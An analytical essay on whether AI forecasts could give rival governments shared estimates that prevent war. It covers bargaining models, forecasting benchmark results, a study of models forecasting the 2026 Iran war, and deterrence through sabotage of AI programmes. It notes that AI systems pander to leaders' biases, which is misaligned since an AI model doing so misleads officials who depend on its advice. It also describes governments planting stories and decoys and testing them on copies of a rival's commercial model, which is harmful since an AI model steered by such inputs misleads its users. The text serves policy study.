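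The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the hopeful case in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from the research organisation RAND. She thinks most crises escalate because governments misread each other's signals, intentions or limits, not because they want war. Artificial general intelligence, by which she means a system that can reason, learn and plan for itself across many fields, could forecast the consequences of a move. Before imposing a blockade, a government could use it to estimate the effect on its rival's domestic politics, or the chance that armed groups allied to the rival would widen the conflict. The system would advise leaders, not choose targets or control weapons.

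If rivals used the same AI systems, their forecasts could be similar even if their aims differed. Kreps thinks AI's tendency to make things more alike, which critics complain about in writing and art, would be useful in a crisis because two governments with similar forecasts would have a common starting point for talks. Even partial agreement about the likely consequences of a move would help.

The arithmetic of bargaining supports her last point. In the earlier example, the challenger put its chance of winning at 0.75 and the holder put it at 0.40. That difference of 0.35 ruled out a deal because war cost only 0.20 in total. A common forecast that only halved the difference, to 0.175, would open a narrow range of deals.

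Kreps envisions governments and companies each building their own systems, rather than the United Nations running a single one. They would agree on how to test the systems, what assumptions to feed in and what form the results should take. Joining would be voluntary, and everyone would keep control of their own system.

She assumes a moderate level of transparency. Important governments and competing companies could see how well AI systems score on tests, how much computing power their developers use and what the developers disclose, while designs and training data could stay secret. This would let a government judge how good its rival's forecasting system is, but it would not reveal the state of the rival's submarines. A common system given public facts could therefore correct misjudgement, where two governments read the same facts differently, but most private information would stay private.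 Correcting misjudgement may be enough to allow a deal in some disputes. In the earlier example where two estimates added up to 1.35, it made a deal possible without either side giving up a secret.

Kreps accepts that states may not want even this much openness. A state that discloses its progress may lose out if its rival does not, and she thinks China might see an advantage in secrecy. She answers that states can disclose a little at a time and that outsiders can track computing power and energy use without intrusive inspections. But outsiders can learn from electricity use only that a data centre is running, not which forecast a cabinet has read or whether anyone believed it.

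She also grants that governments might treat a system's output as neutral truth, and a shared system could then give both sides the same flawed assumption.

### Why nobody could check a forecast of war

In an essay for the same collection, Fearon argues that some limits on prediction would hold for any AI, however capable. He raises them mainly to show that AI won't let a state safely destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, but they apply to forecasts of war in general.

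Randomness limits what AI can predict. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no system can anticipate the choice before the order goes out. Complexity is another limit. Whether the United States and China will fight in 2028, or whether such a war would turn nuclear, depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. Fearon compares the task to predicting next week's lottery numbers.

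Neither limit rules out a shared estimate, because rivals need only probabilities to bargain. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two routes, and an attack succeeds 80% of the time on the unguarded route and 40% of the time on the guarded one. If the attacker chooses a route by tossing a coin, nobody can say how the attack will go, but both sides can put its chance of success at 60% and settle on that basis.

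Fearon's doubt about probabilities is harder to answer. Military planners want to forecast events for which there are no real test data, so they have to rely on models and simulations, which contain many assumptions and simplifications. AI might improve these, he writes, but it will be very hard to tell whether the new forecasts are better or are "in fact highly misleading".

It would take many wars to show which of two AI systems gives better estimates. Suppose one system gives attackers of a certain kind a 0.70 chance of winning, a second gives them 0.50, and the first is right. Each victory for an attacker multiplies the odds that the first system is better by 0.7 / 0.5, or 1.4, and each defeat multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Starting from even odds, ten wars with seven attacker victories bring the odds to only about 2.3 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 takes about 36 comparable wars. Powell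 counted 78 wars between states in the 170 years to 1985, and few of those resembled each other closely.

Kirshner points out that thoughtful experts hold different theories of war. The same applies to AI systems, because any system that forecasts wars must contain some theory of how they go, whether its builders wrote the theory in or the system learned it from books. A government can therefore reasonably reject a forecast it dislikes.

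Governments can test some parts of an estimate, such as how often a drone gets past a jammer or how quickly a division moves by rail. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, similarly recommend that evaluators check AI on limited sub-tasks and that people put the results together. But two general staffs could accept every measurement and still disagree about which of the measured capabilities decides a war.

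### How well AI forecasts now

AI has become very good at forecasting events whose outcomes people can check. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Half its questions are about data series such as interest rates, share prices and counts of violent incidents. The other half come from public forecasting sites and prediction markets, and many of those are about one-off political events.

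The Forecasting Research Institute found in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters in July 2026. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models.

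That comparison has a weakness, because the superforecasters answered their questions only once, in July 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for the difference between those questions and later ones. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a human score that stays fixed. The firm has a commercial interest, since it sells human forecasts, but the institute also says that the comparison grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

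Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem by comparing its professional forecasters with a team of the best bots in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores since 2024. A score of zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Professionals' lead statistically significant? |
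|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' remaining lead is far too small to distinguish from luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

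The choice of system still matters a great deal. The summer team was made up of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 would have finished about 12 points behind the professionals. A government can use past records to pick the best systems for ordinary questions, but no system has a record of forecasting who wins wars.

### A war the models had not read about

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (March 2026), Li, Li and Zhou tested language models on the war that began on 28 February, when Israel and the United States struck Iran. The models' training had ended before the war, so they could not have memorised what happened. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave each model only the news published before each one, from 158 articles at the first moment to 1,787 at the last. They asked the models 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran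 would try to disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and had them give a probability for each answer.

The models' analyses often went beyond what politicians were saying. Just before the strikes, several models produced the argument that the United States had sent so many forces to the region that it could hardly withdraw them without large concessions. The models were most reliable on economic and logistical matters and less reliable where several governments were sending ambiguous signals.

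None of the 42 questions was about who would win. The models came closest to addressing this when the researchers asked whether the United States might send ground troops. The models reasoned that air strikes alone would probably not change the regime or secure nuclear material.

At first the systems tended to predict that the conflict would be contained quickly, but they predicted a longer war as it unfolded. A system that predicts a short war will usually underestimate the war's costs. Since the bargaining range is exactly as wide as the two sides' combined costs, two governments that trusted such a system would see less room for a deal than there was. If war costs each side 0.20 and the system estimates 0.10, they would see a range of 0.20 instead of 0.40.

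### From tournament questions to "who would win?"

ForecastBench scores measure how well a system predicts near-term events, often ones for which other people have already published forecasts. On the market questions, entrants see the price that a prediction market had set ten days before the forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates what an entrant would score by submitting that price. The scale runs from 0 to 100, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, according to the institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored about 71, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

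The best forecasters, human and machine, seem to add only a little information beyond the market price. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. When the institute ran its own plain models without showing them the price, they scored 51.5, little better than a coin flip. Those models lacked the search tools that the leading systems use, so the figure probably understates what AI can do alone. But there is no deep, well-informed market on the result of a war that two governments are trying to avoid.

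The question "Who would win if we fought?" also differs in form from those on ForecastBench. Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the benchmark asks only yes-or-no questions and that most of those resolved so far had short horizons. The rivals' question is conditional, because it asks what would follow from something that may never happen. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there told him that performance was improving gradually and was probably still below that of the top superforecasters.

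Even an excellent forecast of who would win if war broke out can mislead a government that is bargaining. In the earlier example, the holder is equally likely to face a strong challenger, who would win 75% of the time, or a weak one, who would win 25% of the time. The holder makes its low offer, the weak challenger accepts and only the strong one fights. A system that correctly predicts the winner if there is a war will therefore give the challenger a 75% chance. But if the two went to war whether the challenger was strong or weak, the challenger would win only half the time. A weak challenger that took the forecast as its own chance of winning would believe it had a 75% chance when it had 25%. The same selection affects the historical record, which contains only the wars that somebody chose to fight.

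The two sides need a causal forecast, meaning a forecast of what a war would lead to regardless of what brought it about. Alexander says the institute is studying such forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what the change causes. The game supplies the test data that Fearon says are missing for real wars, but only for an invented world whose rules somebody wrote.

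Matching expert forecasters is a modest standard for predicting how a war will go, because experts can misjudge wars. Before the invasion of Ukraine, well-informed officials thought Kyiv might fall within three days.

A shared estimate is useful only if it is accurate, both sides have access to it, neither can falsify its inputs, and each knows that the other believes it. AI makes some of these conditions easier to meet and others harder.

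### Accuracy

Two governments can agree on a wrong estimate, but only for as long as they both believe it. Suppose war costs each side 0.10 and a common system gives the challenger a 0.60 chance of winning, but the challenger's generals know of a weapon that the system's estimate leaves out. If they put the chance at 0.85, the challenger will refuse anything below 0.75, while the holder, who still trusts the system, will concede no more than 0.70. An estimate therefore has to be accurate enough that neither side's own knowledge leads it to abandon the estimate.

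AI helps most with what can be seen and counted. It can examine far more satellite pictures than any staff of analysts and check them against shipping records, procurement notices and local news. That should reduce errors such as outsiders estimating that a country has 400 combat aircraft when it has 550. It would do less to prevent the error that mattered in Ukraine in 2022, when forecasters misjudged Ukrainian resistance despite having accurate pictures of Russian troops.

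AI could also correct leaders' judgement. In the earlier example, two overconfident governments each overrated their own chance of winning by 0.15, so their estimates added up to 1.30 and no deal was possible. If an AI system persuaded just one leader to accept the evidence, the total would fall to 1.15 and the governments could settle.

But a system may tell leaders what they want to hear. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in his essay for the RAND collection that AI systems readily pander to human biases. Suppose each government has its own system, which moves its answer part of the way from what the evidence supports toward what its leader already believes. In the example, a deal is still possible as long as both systems move less than two thirds of the way. Beyond that, the two estimates add up to more than 1.20.

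By this calculation, even a rather flattering system could help a leader who would otherwise consult nobody. It does harm when it replaces advisers who would have reported the evidence accurately, or when it makes the leader more confident in a belief he had held with some doubt. A ministry that commissions its own system may also prefer one that agrees with official doctrine, and the company that builds it has an incentive to comply to keep the contract.

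### Access on both sides

Skilled forecasting is becoming cheap. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. A small state could soon forecast nearly as well as a large one if both had the same information. But it would not have the same satellites, spies or intercepted messages, so the two governments could use identical systems and get different answers.

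Better prediction also gives states a reason to hide information. States want to avoid costly wars, but they also want good terms, and a state whose rival can work out the least it would accept will get exactly that. It will probably respond with new kinds of secrecy. When satellites exposed ships and troop movements, hidden advantages, such as secret access to a rival's computer networks, became more valuable. Military strength and the cost of a war are hard to predict and easy to misrepresent, so better prediction may not reduce private information. Similarly, states in Meirowitz and Sartori's models start with no secrets and create some by arming unpredictably.

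AI's effect on the risk of war may depend on who the rivals are. If both are great powers, AI helps each side predict the other but also helps each avoid being predicted, so the risk of war caused by private information may hardly change. If a great power faces a small state or a rebel group, only the great power gains much. If it can work out what its weaker opponent would accept, it can offer that and avoid the war.

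This prediction about unequal pairs is less certain than it looks. Rebels who hide among civilians have few bases or convoys to photograph. Good but imperfect knowledge on one side can also be worse for peace than none, because it can lead a cautious government to offer less than it otherwise would. And where the prediction holds and war is avoided, the weaker side is worse off, because it can no longer pass for strong and get better terms. It therefore has a strong reason to spend heavily on staying hidden.

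### Inputs that a rival cannot falsify

The study of the 2026 war shows how easily inputs can mislead a model. The day before the strikes, American and Iranian negotiators were meeting in Geneva, and Omani mediators reported significant progress. When the researchers asked whether the United States might put sanctions and diplomacy ahead of force, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave those reports a lot of weight and rated that path much more likely than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Li and colleagues call the reports diplomatic smokescreens, though it is unclear whether anyone meant them to deceive. Gemini also overestimated the chance that Britain would join the strikes, apparently because opposition politicians were loudly demanding it.

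A government that knows which model its rival relies on can do this on purpose. It can plant news stories, stage negotiations or park dummy tanks where satellites will see them. Armies have always deceived human analysts in similar ways, but they could not first test a deception on a copy of the analyst. If the rival uses a commercial model, the deceiver can buy access to the same one and test deceptions until one works. Pozniak and Sania warn that counterparts can exploit the weaknesses of AI systems in foreign policy, and that when several governments depend on the same few suppliers, one flaw can affect them all.

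Deception can cause war even when it makes the deceiver look strong. Suppose strong and weak challengers are equally likely, and the holder's system always recognises a strong one, but weak ones can sometimes fool it with decoys. As long as the decoys work less than 40% of the time, a report of strength still leaves the holder more than 71% sure that it faces a strong challenger, so it makes the high offer and there is no war. If they work more often, strong challengers can no longer prove that they aren't bluffing, and the holder makes the low offer to everybody. Every strong challenger then fights, and the risk of war jumps from zero to 50%.

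AI also makes some deceptions harder. When a system can compare pictures with fuel deliveries, rail traffic and soldiers' posts on social media, a deceiver has to keep all of these consistent. Such comparisons reveal more about large forces than about a new weapon in a laboratory, and almost nothing about resolve.

To get around the problem, both governments could enter their secrets into a common system that hid each side's inputs from the other and published only the estimate. The system would be like the neutral clerk in Fey and Ramsay's analysis. Unless it could check the inputs, a weak state would gain by claiming to be strong. Their result covers every bargaining procedure that leaves both sides free to fight, so a more capable system would face the same problem. Fearon makes the related point that no AI system can find a method that guarantees honest answers in every problem of collective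 choice, because a theorem rules it out.

### Knowing that the other side believes it

If both governments privately run good systems and both get 0.60, they still don't have a shared estimate, because neither knows the other's result. The holder may suspect that the challenger's secret system gives a higher figure, or that the challenger hasn't found a flaw in the holder's defences. In the earlier example of the hidden flaw, both governments knew the true odds but went to war because the holder could not tell what the challenger knew.

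Published AI forecasts could help rivals reach estimates they would both accept. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock was struck by the fundamental disagreements among well-qualified analysts about the course of the Cold War. If each rival ran its own AI system on the same public inputs, as Kreps proposes, and the published results were similar, each would have some evidence of what the other's experts were telling their leaders.

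Close results would be weaker evidence that the forecast was right, because AI systems trained on much the same text and reading the same news will tend to make the same mistakes. Entrants on ForecastBench can likewise agree with each other by staying near one market price. Shared sources make rivals' forecasts more likely to match, so it is harder for either rival to know whether a match reflects accuracy. A general with private doubts could fairly point this out to his government.

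Most of the systems that matter will also stay hidden. Pozniak and Sania observe that states have strategic reasons to hide which AI they use for intelligence and diplomacy and what data they use it on, and that suppliers have commercial reasons to say little. Outsiders have barely begun to assess such uses. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 research records, mostly by title and abstract, and identified only 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy.

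Leaders must believe the forecast as well as receive it, and Alexander remarks that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously. A leader can publish and praise a common estimate while privately trusting his generals. He can also privately accept the estimate while claiming to have a more favorable one. A challenger that accepts the common figure of 0.60 would settle for anything above 0.50, but it will get more if the holder thinks the challenger's secret national system gives a figure of 0.75. The holder cannot inspect that system, so it has to judge the claim as it would any other boast.

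## What better estimates would change in a conflict over AI leadership

A state leads in AI if it has the most capable AI systems, and governments want to lead because they expect it to bring wealth and military power. The main rivals now are the United States and China. If either came to fear the other's lead, it might use force to slow the other down, with results ranging from a hacked data centre to a general war.

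In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists the possible targets of an attack: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models themselves, and the researchers and investors behind them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, ranks the possible attacks by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks and anonymous sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut cables. Killing researchers and launching missiles at data centres are more severe. The most severe are nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across much of a continent. Delaney thinks an attacker is much less likely to use the severe methods than the mild ones. But the mild ones are harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

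Neither government necessarily wants such a fight. Mueller points out that China might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first, then copy their work and try to put it to better use.

The two governments can disagree about four things:

- who is ahead, and by how much
- what a lead would bring
- how far a rival would go to stop it
- how the winner would behave

Satellites and tests of AI models help determine who is ahead, but no measurement made today can show how a government will behave once it is far stronger.

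### Who is ahead

Computing power is the easiest part of an AI programme to estimate. In the RAND collection, Brundage writes that companies and governments already make informed estimates of how much computing power others have. A few extremely expensive factories make the most advanced chips, so outsiders can roughly track where the chips go. Anyone can also test a model that a company has released.

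Brundage lists what this leaves out. A country can run a data centre on another country's soil, which hides who controls it. The same chips can train a chatbot or a weapon system, and outside signals are unlikely to show which. Better algorithms can also get more out of the same chips, and a rival cannot see those improvements in photographs.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models varied widely in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put Chinese models 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference at about 3%. Other estimates measure the gap in time. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models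 are now just 4 months behind* put the lag at four months, but looked only at Chinese models that anyone can download. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing American limits on chip exports, Chinese chips that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

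Two estimates of the same gap, 3% and nine months, can both be right. Suppose the best American model scores 90 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 87, which is about 3% lower. If American models took nine months to climb from 87 to 90, the Chinese model is nine months behind. Scores often rise slowly as they near a test's maximum, so a small difference in points can correspond to a long delay.

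Unreleased models add more uncertainty. Suppose the best public Chinese model is four months behind the best public American one. If American companies have an in-house model five months ahead of their best public one, and Chinese companies have one that is one month ahead of theirs, the real gap is eight months. A government that relies on public tests would estimate it at four.

The current gap may also be a poor guide to the future one. In an essay posted in December, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If much of their progress depends on American models, the gap might narrow when American companies slow down and widen when they guard their models better.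 Two governments could therefore agree that the gap is four months but expect very different gaps a year later.

Better information about the gap can calm a government that overrates its rival, but it can also alarm one that didn't know about a rival's unreleased model. Detailed knowledge of a rival's data centres also helps an attacker. Brundage suggests reducing "dark compute", the computing power whose use outsiders cannot account for. If two governments did this, each would know that the other was not hiding a large project, and neither would have to reveal much about its algorithms.

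### What a lead would bring

Delaney notes that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than using espionage to track a rival's progress. But a government's fear of a rival's lead depends mainly on the effects it expects the technology to have. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think that war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unlikely in absolute terms. In a later report, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025), they describe the danger as greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if those leaders expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last.

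Clark thinks this creates a dilemma for advisers. If they convince leaders that AI will transform the world, they may make an attack more likely, but few people would defend keeping leaders uninformed.

The two-period example of preventive war shows why informing leaders can be dangerous. The state about to take the lead in AI has the challenger's role, and its rival has the holder's. As before, the good is worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow, and a war today is worth 1.2 to the rival. Let b be the probability, accepted by both governments, that a lead will be decisive. If it is, the leader's chance of winning a war rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and the rival gets nothing tomorrow. If it isn't, the leader's chance rises only to 0.5, and the rival gets 0.4. Peace is therefore worth at most

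1 + 0.4(1 − b) = 1.4 − 0.4b

to the rival. This is at least 1.2 only if b is 0.5 or less. If b is higher, the rival attacks, even though the two governments agree about today's odds, tomorrow's odds and b. This is the same commitment problem as before.

When b is low, disagreement about it can cause a war that a shared estimate would prevent. Suppose the leader is sure that its lead will be ordinary and assumes that its rival agrees. It expects the rival to get 0.4 tomorrow, so it concedes 0.8 today, which it thinks is just enough to prevent an attack. But the rival puts b at 0.25 and expects only 0.3 tomorrow, so it attacks. A leader that knew its rival's estimate would have conceded 0.9 and avoided the war.

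Now suppose both governments receive the same forecast of whether a lead will be decisive, and each knows that the other has it. The table shows the chance of war, assuming their starting belief is accurate and the leader concedes as much as peace requires.

| Starting value of b | No forecast | Forecast that is right 80% of the time | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 44% | 40% |
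| 0.6 | 100% | 56% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Two governments that start with b at 0.4 are at peace, but they have a 44% chance of receiving a forecast that the lead will be decisive, which raises b to 0.73 and brings war. Two that start at 0.6 would fight without a forecast, and a forecast that the lead will be ordinary lowers b to 0.27 and prevents the war. Even a perfect forecast brings war in exactly those cases where a lead would be decisive, whereas in the final-offer model a perfect report on the challenger's strength ended the risk of war.

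The effect of better forecasts depends on what governments believe now. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and that most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual competition and no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. If he is right, b is probably low on both sides. Better forecasts would then relieve little fear, and a convincing forecast of a decisive lead could do a lot of harm.

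Governments are likely to ask for such forecasts anyway. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise whose participants wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether a lead in AGI would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from self-reinforcing advantages. Kreps hopes that AI forecasts will steady governments in a crisis, but there has been no AGI lead to check a forecast against.

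The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the leader will give up the whole of today's good to keep the peace. If it will concede at most 0.9, peace fails once b is above 0.25. The threshold also depends on the leader being the weaker side today, with a 0.3 chance of winning. If the two were evenly matched now and the leader were willing to concede everything, the rival would never attack, because war would be worth only 0.8 to it and peace could be worth at least 1.

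This may help explain another finding of Burdette and Demelash, that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state with a monopoly is strong today and expects its advantage to shrink. Suppose its rival has only a 0.1 chance of winning a war now. War today is worth 1.6 to the state with the monopoly, and it attacks if it expects the rival's chance to rise above 0.3. A state trying to prevent a monopoly may have to attack from a much weaker position.

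### Nuclear weapons and the value of a lead

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to be decisive between nuclear powers, because even enormous economic growth from it would not let a state safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Before nuclear weapons, a state could destroy an enemy's cities only after defeating its army. A nuclear state can destroy them even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 2% of China's population, 7% of the United States' and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

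To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. If there were 100 such targets and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one survived to strike back. As with other forecasts of war, nobody could test an estimate of the attack's success beforehand.

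Defence has a similar problem. The rival could use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or small bombs smuggled in before a war. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its airfields.

In the two-period example, nuclear weapons lower b and make war more expensive. If a war today costs the rival C, it attacks only when

b > C / 0.4.

With C at 0.2, this gives the earlier threshold of 0.5. With C at 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.75, and at 0.4 or above the rival never attacks, even if it is certain that the lead will be decisive. A nuclear war would put C far above 0.4.

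The argument does not rule out every conflict. States without nuclear weapons lack this protection. Fearon also accepts that better AI targeting could help a state seize less vital territory, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear weapons prevent an attack only if leaders trust them to, and Brundage warns that a state that thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear weapons may feel it has to strike first. According to a LawAI article, if AGI did undermine nuclear deterrence, the danger would be grave whoever won the race, because states would take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

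A credible assessment that a country's submarines would survive an attack could therefore prevent a war. But if the testing problem keeps anyone from reliably estimating the chance that a first strike would work, the defender can't know precisely how safe it is either. Fearon proposes making the weapons harder to find and destroy, which protects a country even if its estimates are poor.

### How far a rival would go

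Fearon compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, where size and strength decide who wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. In the auction, the side that cares more can prevail over the stronger one. An estimate of who would win on the battlefield is therefore less useful in a nuclear crisis, because the governments need to know each other's resolve, and AI does little to reveal it.

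Each government would also have to work out how much it cares about leading in AI. Sorokin and Winter find that such knowledge makes peace more likely, but their finding may not apply here, because both governments are largely unsure of the same thing, what a lead in AI is worth.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use resolve to keep the peace. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to dominate through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They would start with covert interference and, if necessary, escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and wider hostilities. If every state expects this, none should make the attempt. The three also think the threat would give states leverage to demand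 inspections, so that they would not have to rely on spies.

Deterrence of this kind needs a red line so that both sides know what will trigger an attack. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at the point where thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. He expects this stage to last months and to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt it.

Critics doubt that states could recognise when a rival's AI progress justifies an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that AI lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence, where an attack is unmistakable. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also argues that AI takes over research gradually, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. It adds that a model can gain abilities after its training ends, in ways that surprise even its developers.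 It also calls the argument for inspections circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish breaches that it needs those inspections to detect.

The gradual approach also makes false alarms likely. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any month that a rival has crossed the line, and that intelligence agencies judge correctly 90% of the time. When they report a breach, the chance that it is real is only about 16%. If they are right 99% of the time, the chance rises to about 67%. Better intelligence would prevent many mistaken attacks, but about a third of the alarms would still be false. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had these errors in mind when they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

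Delaney answers the objection about red lines by pointing out that NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do to be shot down, yet Russia is still more careful than it would be if NATO ignored every incursion. Delaney adds that attackers can start with small acts of sabotage, which would show where their limits are and leave time to negotiate. Agreed standards would help more. Brundage distinguishes a threat to enforce well-defined safety rules from a surprise strike by a state that has merely become afraid.

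Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American lead in superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. In that case, he sees a 60% chance that China would launch attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that deterrence or sabotage slows AI in this way, and about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. In that second case, the race would continue in better-protected data centres, or there might be war. All three estimates are personal judgements about unprecedented events, so the results are no more reliable than those judgements.

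A rival may gain from sabotage even when it would not gain from war. In the two-period example, suppose the rival can try to sabotage the leader's programme at a cost of 0.05, with an even chance of keeping the lead from being decisive. Success saves the rival 0.4 tomorrow if the lead would otherwise have been decisive. If b is the probability of a decisive lead, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × b, or 0.2b, on average, which exceeds the cost when b is above 0.25. A concession today may not prevent sabotage, because the rival could accept the concession and sabotage the programme anyway, especially if it could do so in secret.

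The simplest model of the race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is a prisoner's dilemma. The US and Chinese economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Knowing the rival's plans would therefore not change either government's choice. In Root's models, the prospect of sudden "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, could make cooperation possible.

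Better estimates of those shared dangers could make war less likely or more likely. If the leading country learned that it might lose control of its own AI, it would want the lead less. But Delaney points out that a superintelligence outside American control could also disempower China, so the same estimate would give China another reason to attack.

Protecting the leader's programme reduces the temptation to sabotage it, even if neither side learns anything new. If the leader spread its work over many well-defended data centres and cut the chance of successful sabotage from one in two to one in ten, an attempt would be worth at most 0.04, which is less than its cost whatever the value of b. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend this kind of resilience, and Mazarr makes it the centre of his alternative to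 MAIM. MIRI's essay gives some evidence that sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and in the strategy games its author had seen, covert attacks by both sides slowed AI development without stopping it.

### How the winner would behave

A rival does not need to fear a decisive lead if it can be sure that the leader will not abuse it, but the commitment problem is hardest to solve here. Delaney's first reason for expecting China to attack is that it would not trust a United States with such a lead to respect its sovereignty. Other countries' disapproval normally discourages states from breaking their promises, but it might not restrain a state with overwhelming power. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics of MAIM that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise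 to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think that the United States could still do something to reassure its rivals. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to destroy another country's sovereignty. Because of these doubts, a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent an attack. The United States might also need to show restraint only until the rival caught up.

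In the two-period example, let u be the chance that the leader would exploit a decisive lead. A leader that would not exploit it leaves the rival 0.4, the same as after an ordinary lead. Peace then holds as long as b × u is at most 0.5. If b is 0.8, the leader only has to persuade its rival that u is no higher than 0.625.

By the same calculation, better forecasts could lead to an attack. Suppose the rival gives a 0.7 chance to each of Patell and Guest's three conditions: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get it if so, and that the leader would then use it. The chance of all three is about 0.34, and the rival does not attack. Now suppose excellent forecasts convince the rival that the first two conditions hold but don't change its distrust of the leader. The chance of all three rises to 0.7, and the rival attacks.

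Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to reducing that distrust. One, the *power shift problem*, is that penalties that matter today may be trivial to a state with overwhelming power. In the example, the leader gains an extra 0.4 by exploiting a decisive lead. If breaking a public promise lowers its payoff by only 0.1 through lost reputation, the promise won't restrain it. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it has the lead and then break it.

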